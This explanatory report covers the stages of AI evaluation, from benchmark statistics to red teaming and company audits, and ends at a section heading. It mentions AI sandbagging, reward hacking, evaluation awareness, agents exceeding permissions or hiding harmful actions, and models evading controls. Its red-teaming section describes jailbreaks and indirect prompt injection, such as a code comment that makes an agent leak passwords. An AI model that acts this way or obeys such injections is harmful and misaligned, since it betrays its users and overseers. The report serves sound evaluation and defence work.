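# Stages of AI System Evaluation: From Benchmarks to Independent Audit

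## What evaluations are for and how the stages differ

AI evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do, how it behaves, and whether the company behind it manages the risks as it claims to. Developers evaluate their systems before deciding whether to release them. Researchers evaluate systems to compare them, buyers to choose one, and governments to decide which rules to write and to check whether companies follow them. The methods range from exam questions that a program marks in minutes to audits in which outsiders spend months reading a company's internal records and interviewing its staff.

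The oldest of these methods is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It began as a research tool. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of MNIST, a 1998 collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Because every team used the same images, one team's 95% accuracy could be compared directly with another's 98%. Outsiders began testing commercial models much later. The earliest entry in METR's *Evaluation reports* covers GPT-4 and Claude and is dated 17 March 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center. In 2026 attention moved from the model to the company. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits of a developer's safety and security practices as a whole. By the end of September, according to NPR's *This is how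 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to host evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture with employee-like access, and six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

### Terms

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found policymakers and practitioners using the terms auditing, red teaming, evaluation and assurance as if they described one activity, yet expecting different things from it. Specifying what the evaluator is examining clears up some of the confusion.

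A *model* is the trained network without the software around it. A *system* is a model together with its tools, instructions, filters and monitoring, as people use it. For example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. An *agent* is a system that works through a task over many steps, using tools and acting on an environment such as a computer's command line. *Safeguards* are measures meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters, monitors and limits on access.

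Results for a model may not hold for the system built around it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help with them when it runs inside an agent that chains many tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

To test an agent, an evaluator needs a *harness*, the software that lets the model act: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out the strongest performance a system can give, and it includes both the choice of harness and the token budget (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads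 and writes). When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the upper limit. A model reported as unable to do a task may therefore only have needed a larger budget.

Brundage and colleagues define *evaluation* as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that run them. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Assessment* covers either or both. For example, counting how often a coding agent deletes files it should have kept is evaluation, while checking the developer's claim that it did this count before release is verification. OpenAI's glossary instead defines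 an evaluation as one particular test and an assessment as the broader judgement drawn from tests, documents and interviews. The wider sense of evaluation is more useful for a subject that ranges from question sets to whole companies, but readers of OpenAI's reports can expect the narrower one.

An *audit* is a systematic check by a qualified party of whether an organisation's claims are true or whether it meets a standard. Definitions differ, which matters because the word carries authority. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) applies it to structured evaluations that aim to identify risks and improve transparency, which would include much ordinary testing. Brundage and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires a *third party*, meaning an assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer, with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that auditing in this full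 sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. However, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Barnes, METR's founder, had earlier clarified that METR never meant to claim to have audited anything. A buyer therefore learns rather little from the phrase "independently audited" without knowing what the auditor was able to see.

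### Five questions

An evaluation can answer several quite different questions, and a test that suits one of them can be useless for another.

A *capability* evaluation measures what the system can do, so the evaluator should give the system its best credible chance, with a good harness and a generous budget. Grey and Segerie note that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If scores are still rising with effort, OpenAI recommends reporting the result as a lower bound.

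A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, a model that can deceive people may or may not do so by default. Evaluators want to observe this default behaviour, so pushing the system to its limit would defeat the purpose. OpenAI's playbook sets aside claims about propensity as unresolved, partly because a harness that supports longer work may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators must watch for.

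Whether safeguards hold depends on who is trying to get around them. OpenAI considers a human attacker with a stated level of skill and resources. Grey and Segerie also consider the case in which the model itself tries to get around the controls, and they call a test of this a control evaluation. Testing safeguards is different from testing capability. If a system declines to write attack code, that is a good result in a test of safeguards but close to missing data in a capability test, because it hides what the system could have done.

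To compare a system with others, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. A shared harness makes the comparison fairer, but it may lack a feature that one of the systems needs. A ranking can therefore be sound even if every score in it understates what the systems can do.

To check whether a company does what it says, evaluators have to look at release checklists and incident logs and talk to staff, because prompting a model can't answer that question. This evidence bears on things like whether customers get the same version that the evaluators tested.

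*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed template for documenting evaluations, states that an evaluation supports claims only within its scope, so a rigorous measurement of mathematical problem-solving supports no claim about creative writing or robustness. A score can mislead even within that scope. The model may have seen the questions in training or may look up the answers during the test (*contamination*), or it may get a high score through a shortcut that doesn't show the ability being measured (*reward hacking*). It may also recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and deliberately perform below its ability (*sandbagging*).

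### The stages

Most evaluation relies on six methods. They differ in how much access the evaluator needs, and three terms describe access to the model itself. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning. *White-box* access includes everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model).

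| Stage | Question | Who runs it | Access | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well does the model do on set tasks, and how does it compare with others? | Developers, academics, buyers, government bodies | Black-box is usually enough | Research comparison; a first sift before purchase |
| Red teaming: people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave | Which failures can an attacker cause, and do the safeguards hold? | Developers' own teams, hired experts, outside researchers | The system as sold; sometimes versions with weaker safeguards | Release, and what to fix before it |
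| Long agent tasks | How much can the system get done on its own, and what does it do along the way? | Developers and specialist evaluators | The model, a harness, a realistic environment, a large budget; ideally the written reasoning | Release; research comparison |
| Outside testing before release | Do the developer's findings survive someone else's tests? | Third parties, including government institutes | Unreleased versions, some with fewer safeguards; often the written reasoning | Release |
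| Review of a risk report, the developer's written argument about how much risk its systems pose | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Third parties with relevant expertise | Unpublished evidence and methods; answers from staff | Release or continued use; how far regulators and the public can rely on the argument |
| Company audit | Does the company do what it says and what the standard requires? | Independent auditors | Internal records, interviews, and systems that the public never sees | Purchase, insurance, regulation |

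The last column of the table is less settled than it looks. Benchmarks already inform purchasing. NIST, the US standards agency, describes automated benchmarks as useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but warns that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Audits as a condition of purchase are still mostly a hope. Miles Brundage, who founded an institute to promote audits, expects large business customers and insurers to start demanding them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

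The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes regulatory proposals that, in September 2026, ranged from audits of particular uses, to government approval before release, to assessors who work inside the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) ranked what regulators could realistically do with evaluations, with gathering evidence for policy first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing models before sale last.

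As an example to follow through the table, suppose a firm hears that a coding agent is safe to use internally. The agent reads and edits the firm's code and runs commands.

- A benchmark could show that the underlying model writes correct code, and notices security flaws, about as often as its rivals.
- Red teaming could reveal whether an instruction that an attacker hides in a code comment makes the agent send passwords out of the firm.
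- On long tasks, evaluators could watch what the agent does when a step fails six hours in, and whether it deletes files or exceeds its permissions to get the job done.
- Testing by outsiders before release could confirm that those results don't depend on the developer having picked the tests.
- A reviewer of the developer's risk report could judge whether the evidence, including evidence the firm will never see, supports the conclusion that the agent is unlikely to sabotage code.
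- An auditor could check that the developer really runs the monitoring it advertises, and that it guards its customers' code against theft.

Even with all six, the firm would have more work to do, because safety in use depends on which repositories the agent can reach and who reviews its changes, and the firm decides both. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that small changes to an application can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override built-in safety features. Brundage and colleagues likewise present their audits as one layer, to be supplemented by a separate assessment of each high-risk deployment.

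The stages in the table widen in scope from a model to a system to a company, and the access generally gets deeper. Later stages depend on earlier ones, so a contaminated benchmark weakens everything that cites it. A risk report's argument rests largely on test results, and at the second assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to check whether staff ran them as described.

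A later stage does not make an earlier one unnecessary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. The experiments needed infrastructure that few outsiders have, so third parties reviewed the methods and results instead of repeating the experiments. Their comments improved the final procedure, but the review still relied on OpenAI's own measurements.

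The opposite mistake is to stop early. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when an evaluator assesses one part correctly but is wrong about the whole. A flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool with broader permissions is not, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without any of the filters that the red team tested. But Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluation, told NPR that widening the scope from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance at each step, and she called the result a mess.

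In practice the stages overlap. Before the launch of GPT-5, outside groups tested early versions while OpenAI ran its own evaluations. The outside tests included a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio and METR's measurement of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, an exercise that used red teaming to assess a company. Because of such overlap, Bogen treats independence and breadth as separate scales. A narrow test can be fully independent, and a company can run a very broad inquiry on itself. A lower position in the table does not indicate higher quality.

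Evaluation also runs in cycles, in which evaluators test a system, developers fix the problems found, and evaluators test again before anyone decides whether to release it. Each fix changes the system, as do new tools and altered filters introduced after launch. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it still holds.

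## Scoring a model on a fixed set of questions

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions or short tasks (*items*) that a model gets right. Two official guides explain how to produce one well. NIST released the first, a draft numbered AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The second is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide is for third parties who run benchmarks built by others, and doesn't cover writing new items or interpreting results.

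### Running the test

An evaluator should first write down what ability the test is meant to measure and why. "Fixes a reported bug in an unfamiliar Python project without breaking the existing tests" is specific enough to settle which items belong in the benchmark, while "good at coding" is too vague. The International Network also wants evaluators to state what they have left out and to measure the parts of a compound ability separately.

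Most evaluators will pick an existing benchmark, and the network advises them to read some of its items where they can. They should also check how difficult the items are, since items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong can't distinguish between models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with stable, checkable answers and work less well for subjective tasks or ones that involve people.

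*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends that anyone writing new items define the whole range of tasks that the ability covers and then sample from it. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% used only datasets that happened to be at hand. It also helps to have a second expert answer each new item without seeing the answer key.

Evaluators usually have to experiment with prompts and settings before the final run. They should do this on items that won't count toward the final score, because otherwise they will pick whichever prompt happens to suit the scored items and the score will be too high. The network calls tuning on the scored items one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. This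 split is a problem for small benchmarks, because scoring on a quarter of the items doubles the uncertainty. The network says the tuning share can be smaller when the set is very large.

The prompt contains more than the question. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, the instruction for the medical benchmark MedQA was to respond only with A, B, C or D. Other benchmarks put worked examples before each question. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn that a model trained on one chat format may fail dramatically when the test uses another, and that even spacing in the text can change results a lot.

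Several settings also affect the score. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and setting it to zero doesn't remove all the variation, partly because providers process requests in batches. *Reasoning effort* is how much a model works through a problem before answering, and more of it generally raises both the score and the cost. The provider can also affect the score, since two companies may serve the same model with different limits or levels of compression. Evaluators should record all of these settings, as well as whether safeguards were on. The network accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to draw out each one's best performance, as long as the scoring stays the same.

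In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer. Exact matching takes few resources, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. For longer answers, evaluators can use another language model as a judge, give it a written marking scheme, and compare a sample of its marks with human marks. On multiple-choice tests, a program can read the probability that the model assigns to each letter instead of a written answer. El Filali and Bedar think this method may overestimate models that are well tuned to the answer format but reason less well.

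Evaluators should start with a small trial run, keep the complete logs, and compare early results with published scores. A large difference may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version of the model or that the test code has a bug.

### How precise a score is

A benchmark's items are a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked about the same ability. With a different sample, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this idea to import standard statistics into AI evaluation. The *standard error* estimates how much a score would typically vary from one sample of items to another. When every answer is either right or wrong, the formula is

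SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

For example, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, present a benchmark of 544 items on which the five best models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. For a model that attempts each item once and scores 97%, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03/544) = 0.0073, or 0.73 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 1.4 points either way, from 95.6% to 98.4%. Scores of 96% and 98% both fall inside it, so a reader who sees only the two scores can barely tell the models apart. (The formula is also rough this close to 100%, because the model gave only about 16 wrong answers. The Wilson interval, which copes better with extreme scores, runs from 95.2% to 98.1%.)

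The interval narrows with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs 969 items to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 198 items and one attempt at each, a benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Ten attempts at each item would lower this threshold to 7.5 points. Extra attempts average out the variation in a model's answers to the same item, but they can't make up for having few items. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the result less precise.

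#### Comparing two models item by item

The simplest way to compare two models is to treat their scores as unrelated and combine the two standard errors. Suppose model A gets 522 of the 544 items right (96%) and model B gets 533 (98%). B's lead is then 2.0 points, with an interval of about 2.0 points either way, so the interval just reaches zero.

But the two models answered the same items. If the sample happened to include many hard ones, both scores suffered, and the difference between them was affected much less. An item-by-item (or *paired*) comparison takes this into account:

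SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual items. The more closely their scores match from item to item, the larger r is and the narrower the interval. In the example, A failed 22 items and B failed 11, so the width of the interval depends on how many items both models failed.

| Items both fail | Items only A fails | Items only B fails | 95% interval for B's lead |
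|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 11 | −0.04 to 4.08 points |
| 6 | 16 | 5 | 0.38 to 3.66 points |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.84 to 3.20 points |

B's lead is clear if A failed every item that B failed plus 11 more, but it could be chance if their failures never overlapped. The headline scores are the same in every row and can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish item-level results. Miller calls the extra precision from comparing models item by item "free", since many of the same items are usually hard for different models.

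#### Related items

The standard formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

A *clustered* standard error corrects for this by adding a term for how strongly scores within each group are correlated. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths problems in several languages.

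Humanity's First Exam also has related items, since its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. If a model always passed or failed all four prompts in a family, the exam would effectively have only 136 independent items, and the interval around 97% would be 2.9 points either way instead of 1.4. The true margin is probably between the two.

#### These questions, or questions like them

All of these intervals estimate performance on questions similar to those in the benchmark. Some evaluators care only about the actual items, for example when a firm has a fixed list of 300 queries that its system must handle. NIST's *New Report*, on a February 2026 publication about statistical models, separates *benchmark accuracy* (performance on these exact items) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it includes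 the chance variation in which items the benchmark's makers chose.

NIST tested 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, an evaluator can say that one model scored higher on the test, but not that it is better at that kind of question in general.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

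### Whether the items measure the ability

A score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test result is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from tests.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts examined the ability each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring, and its makers' claims, and they found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers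 offered any evidence of construct validity.

The review's reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, and its sample left out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. Still, disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain the finding that nearly half the papers gave no evidence of validity.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that its makers presented as a test of reasoning, as their worked example. To answer correctly, a model has to understand the text, work out the steps, do the arithmetic, and give the answer in the expected form, and a failure at any of these could produce a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but want more care when people claim it tests logical reasoning in general. They recommend measuring the supporting skills separately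 and sorting the wrong answers by cause to see whether the failures involve the ability in question.

Exams written for people can be misleading in subtle ways when used to test models. AIME, a US mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

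Benchmarks can also be checked statistically. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (*convergent validity*) and not with scores on tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). If a supposed test of ethical judgement ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge test, it may mostly be measuring general knowledge. A simpler check, which El Filali and Bedar take from the benchmark designer Ofir Press, is to ask whether a system that solved the benchmark would make a person more productive. A benchmark that involves fixing real software bugs easily passes this check, while one that involves sorting sentences into 19 categories of sentiment probably doesn't.

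### Contamination

Contamination usually shows up as a lower score on new questions of the same kind. When researchers tested models on fresh problems similar to those in GSM8K, performance dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues regard as likely evidence that models had seen the original problems. An evaluator who tries this needs to check that the new questions aren't simply harder, for instance by giving both sets to people.

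Contamination can happen without cheating by the developer, because benchmark questions end up on websites and developers train models on text from the web. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that doesn't require a leak. If researchers keep the training methods that raise a popular benchmark's score and drop the others, the methods become specialised for that benchmark.

The International Network recommends switching off internet access unless the task needs it, to stop models from looking up answers during the test. It also recommends scanning transcripts for signs that a model looked up answers or took other shortcuts.

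The most direct remedy is to keep items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST started in July 2026 to test models on data they can't have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their prompts. Other benchmark makers use a program to generate new items for each test, or include a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark and remove it from their training data. Canary strings work only if developers cooperate, and outsiders can't check secret items for mistakes.

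### Wrong and ambiguous items

A benchmark's answer key can contain many mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The questions needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not apply to the whole benchmark, and even for similar physics questions the standard error formula gives an interval of roughly 9% to 23%. If the rate were 16%, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 84%. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the model would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key.

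Evaluators can often spot a broken question because good models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, lists 107 questions that all of them got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer in the key was to check the pulse. The researchers call such questions candidates for review rather than confirmed errors, because no independent clinician had judged them. This caution seems right to me for any evaluator, because models that learned from similar texts can share a mistake.

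Statistical models can also flag suspicious questions. NIST estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

Once an expert has confirmed the errors, the benchmark's maintainer should correct or remove the affected items, give the new version its own number, and rescore every model on it. Corrections can also change measures other than accuracy, such as how well an agent predicts its own success. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that after researchers removed known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

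### Selective reporting

Developers and evaluators usually produce many more results than they publish. They try several benchmarks, prompts, reasoning settings and numbers of attempts, and can be tempted to report the combination that looks best. If an evaluator compares two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold.

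Some reporting practices are warning signs. A company may report a different set of benchmarks with each release, compare its own model at high reasoning effort with a rival at the default setting, or report *pass@k*, the share of items a model solves at least once in k attempts, beside a rival's single-attempt score. It may also leave out the number of attempts.

The best remedy is *preregistration*, in which evaluators write down and approve the experiments before testing the model. The International Network considers this best practice, and also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded. Evaluators should label each run in the logs as debugging, tuning or final scoring. A buyer can ask for the preregistered plan and compare it with the published results. Without that plan, the buyer has little way to tell how many unfavourable results the developer left out.

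### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-2, for example, is a set of visual puzzles in which a system sees a few examples of a grid changing and has to work out the rule. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test.

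A sign of saturation is that the differences between leading models are smaller than their confidence intervals. Broken questions also matter more at this point, since they may make up a large part of the remaining errors.

One response is to write harder questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors created Humanity's Last Exam because models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). El Filali and Bedar suggest that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch, and that a benchmark where they start at 80% is already useless. That is good advice for tracking progress at the frontier, but a buyer who wants to know whether a cheap model can handle routine work would learn more from a test where such models score somewhere in the middle.

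A high score on a saturated test is still meaningful if the items are sound and uncontaminated. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve nearly all of these puzzles, something o3 could not do. But evaluators need another test to rank today's best models.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. They identified 23 basic skills from mistakes that people had shared on social media after model releases and from other prompts. They wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that failing it would look absurd for such a capable model. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that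 have no steam rising from them. The final benchmark covers 20 skills, and each original question belongs to a family of four closely related prompts.

The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and with four tries they succeeded at least once in every family of related prompts. When required to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

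Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. But anyone who wants to automate a task has to plan for the lower rate, which a single-try score doesn't show.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, so a firm whose work involves reading diagrams can't count on a higher reasoning setting to fix these errors.

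Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if some model had already got it wrong, so a model with a 3% error rate on this benchmark probably has a lower error rate on everyday questions. The five models used to select the questions may also look a little worse than they should compared with other models.

Princeton University researchers also point out that two agents can have the same accuracy while one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. A firm can give the tasks the first agent fails to a person, but it can't do this with the second. The researchers ran each task five times to tell these patterns apart, and found that consistency and other aspects of reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

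### Using a score

Benchmarks are cheap enough to run after every change to a model, and because the questions stay the same, evaluators can compare results over time. Developers use them to catch accidental damage. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a small model whose MMLU score suddenly drops 20 points after a change to its training data. The developer may not care about the MMLU score itself, but the drop shows that something went wrong.

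The firm choosing a coding agent could similarly collect several hundred bugs from its own past projects, keep them private, and run each candidate model on the same set. This would be a good way to drop the weakest candidates before spending money on longer tests, and to check whether an update to the chosen model had made it worse.

If a model scores 90%, the firm still has to examine the 10% it got wrong, because an accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. The Princeton researchers think that 90% may be good enough when a person checks the work but inadequate for an agent that works alone. The firm should also test the product that its staff will use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that results from a developer's programming interface may not carry over to the chatbot. In that comparison, the prompts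 for one science test included 25 solved examples, which few ordinary users would supply.

A low score is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused to answer, misunderstood the required format, or needed a better harness. The evaluator should read a sample of the failed answers before rejecting the model. If many are refusals or formatting errors, the evaluator should fix the test and rerun it on items that nobody used to make the fixes.

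## Searching for failures by attacking the system

A benchmark score measures a system's average performance on a set of questions, but someone who wants to misuse the system looks for the one attempt in a thousand that works and can then reuse it. Red teams therefore try to find out whether a determined adversary can cause a particular failure, and how much effort it takes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes red-team exercises as dynamic because the attacker sees each response before choosing the next move.

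Two kinds of attack come up throughout this work. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets a system to help with something its safeguards should block. A *universal jailbreak* works for many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts against its user.

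### Small failure rates and many attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance p of causing a failure. The chance of at least one failure in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system resists 99.9% of attacks, the probability that it fails at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
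|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A test that finds no failures only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. By the same formula, if a red team makes n attempts and none succeeds, the highest plausible failure rate (at 95% confidence) is about 3/n. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the rate is probably below 1%. But a system with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

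Attempts in a real attack aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. VentureBeat reported on February 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in which a single injection attempt against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, though 24 attempts would have almost guaranteed a success if each had independently had a 17.8% chance. The difference is presumably because some targets were much harder than others.

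The opposite error is more dangerous. The 1% bound covers only attempts like the ones in the test, and real attackers study what failed and try something else. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that such adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A red team also needs to vary its attacks, because trying 300 rewordings of one idea shows little more than whether that idea works.

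### Planning the exercise

#### The harm

The red team should begin by writing down what would count as a failure. For the firm that wants to use a coding agent, "the agent leaks secrets" is too vague, but the firm can check its logs to see whether "the agent sends a working password to an address outside the firm."

Harm is harder to define when the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four categories. It prohibits some uses outright, such as making ransomware. It also aims to block "high-risk dual use", which includes much of the ordinary work of professional security testers. It expects to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, and it doesn't intend to block benign ones such as debugging, so getting the model to debug a program doesn't count as a successful attack.

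#### The attacker

An *attacker model* is a set of assumptions about the attacker's skill, access and budget. The budget can be a number of attempts, hours of work, money or computing time. For the coding agent, the firm might assume a competent programmer who can post to a public repository that the agent reads, doesn't know the agent's instructions, and can make 200 attempts.

In Dziemian and colleagues' study, the attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source. The attacker can see the conversation so far and knows exactly which action to make the agent take, but can't adapt to the agent's behavior because the agent responds only once. Real attackers usually know less, though some can keep attacking for longer. The researchers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

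OpenAI advises testers to match their tests to the attacker the claim is about. If the claim concerns expert misuse, a test with simple prompts supports only a narrower claim. A test with far too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

Red teams may also get access that no criminal would have. OpenAI has let testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switch off some of its protections to probe the others separately. This helps testers find weaknesses quickly, but an outsider may need longer to find the same ones.

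#### Experts, contests and programs

Human experts are the best choice when the team needs new kinds of attack, but they are scarce. A public contest brings in many more people and ideas, though the organisers can't control how much effort goes into each system. Programs can try a very large number of attacks and repeat them after every change to the system, but they search only in the ways their designers built in, so automation alone can miss attacks a person would think of.

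#### Judging, fixing and testing again

Dziemian and colleagues used two judges for most of their scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Small judging errors matter when failures are rare. If a system never fails but the judge wrongly flags one response in 200, the measured failure rate will be 0.5%. When the judge reports only a few successful attacks, people should therefore check them.

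After a fix, the red team should repeat the old attacks and then look for new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both steps for Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. The red team should also withhold some successful attacks from the engineers who make the fix. If the fix stops only the attacks the engineers saw, they have probably patched the examples without removing the weakness.

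The retest should also include ordinary requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also refuses more legitimate work, so a report on safeguards should give both the rate of attacks caught and the rate of legitimate requests refused.

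### A public contest with 1.8 million attacks

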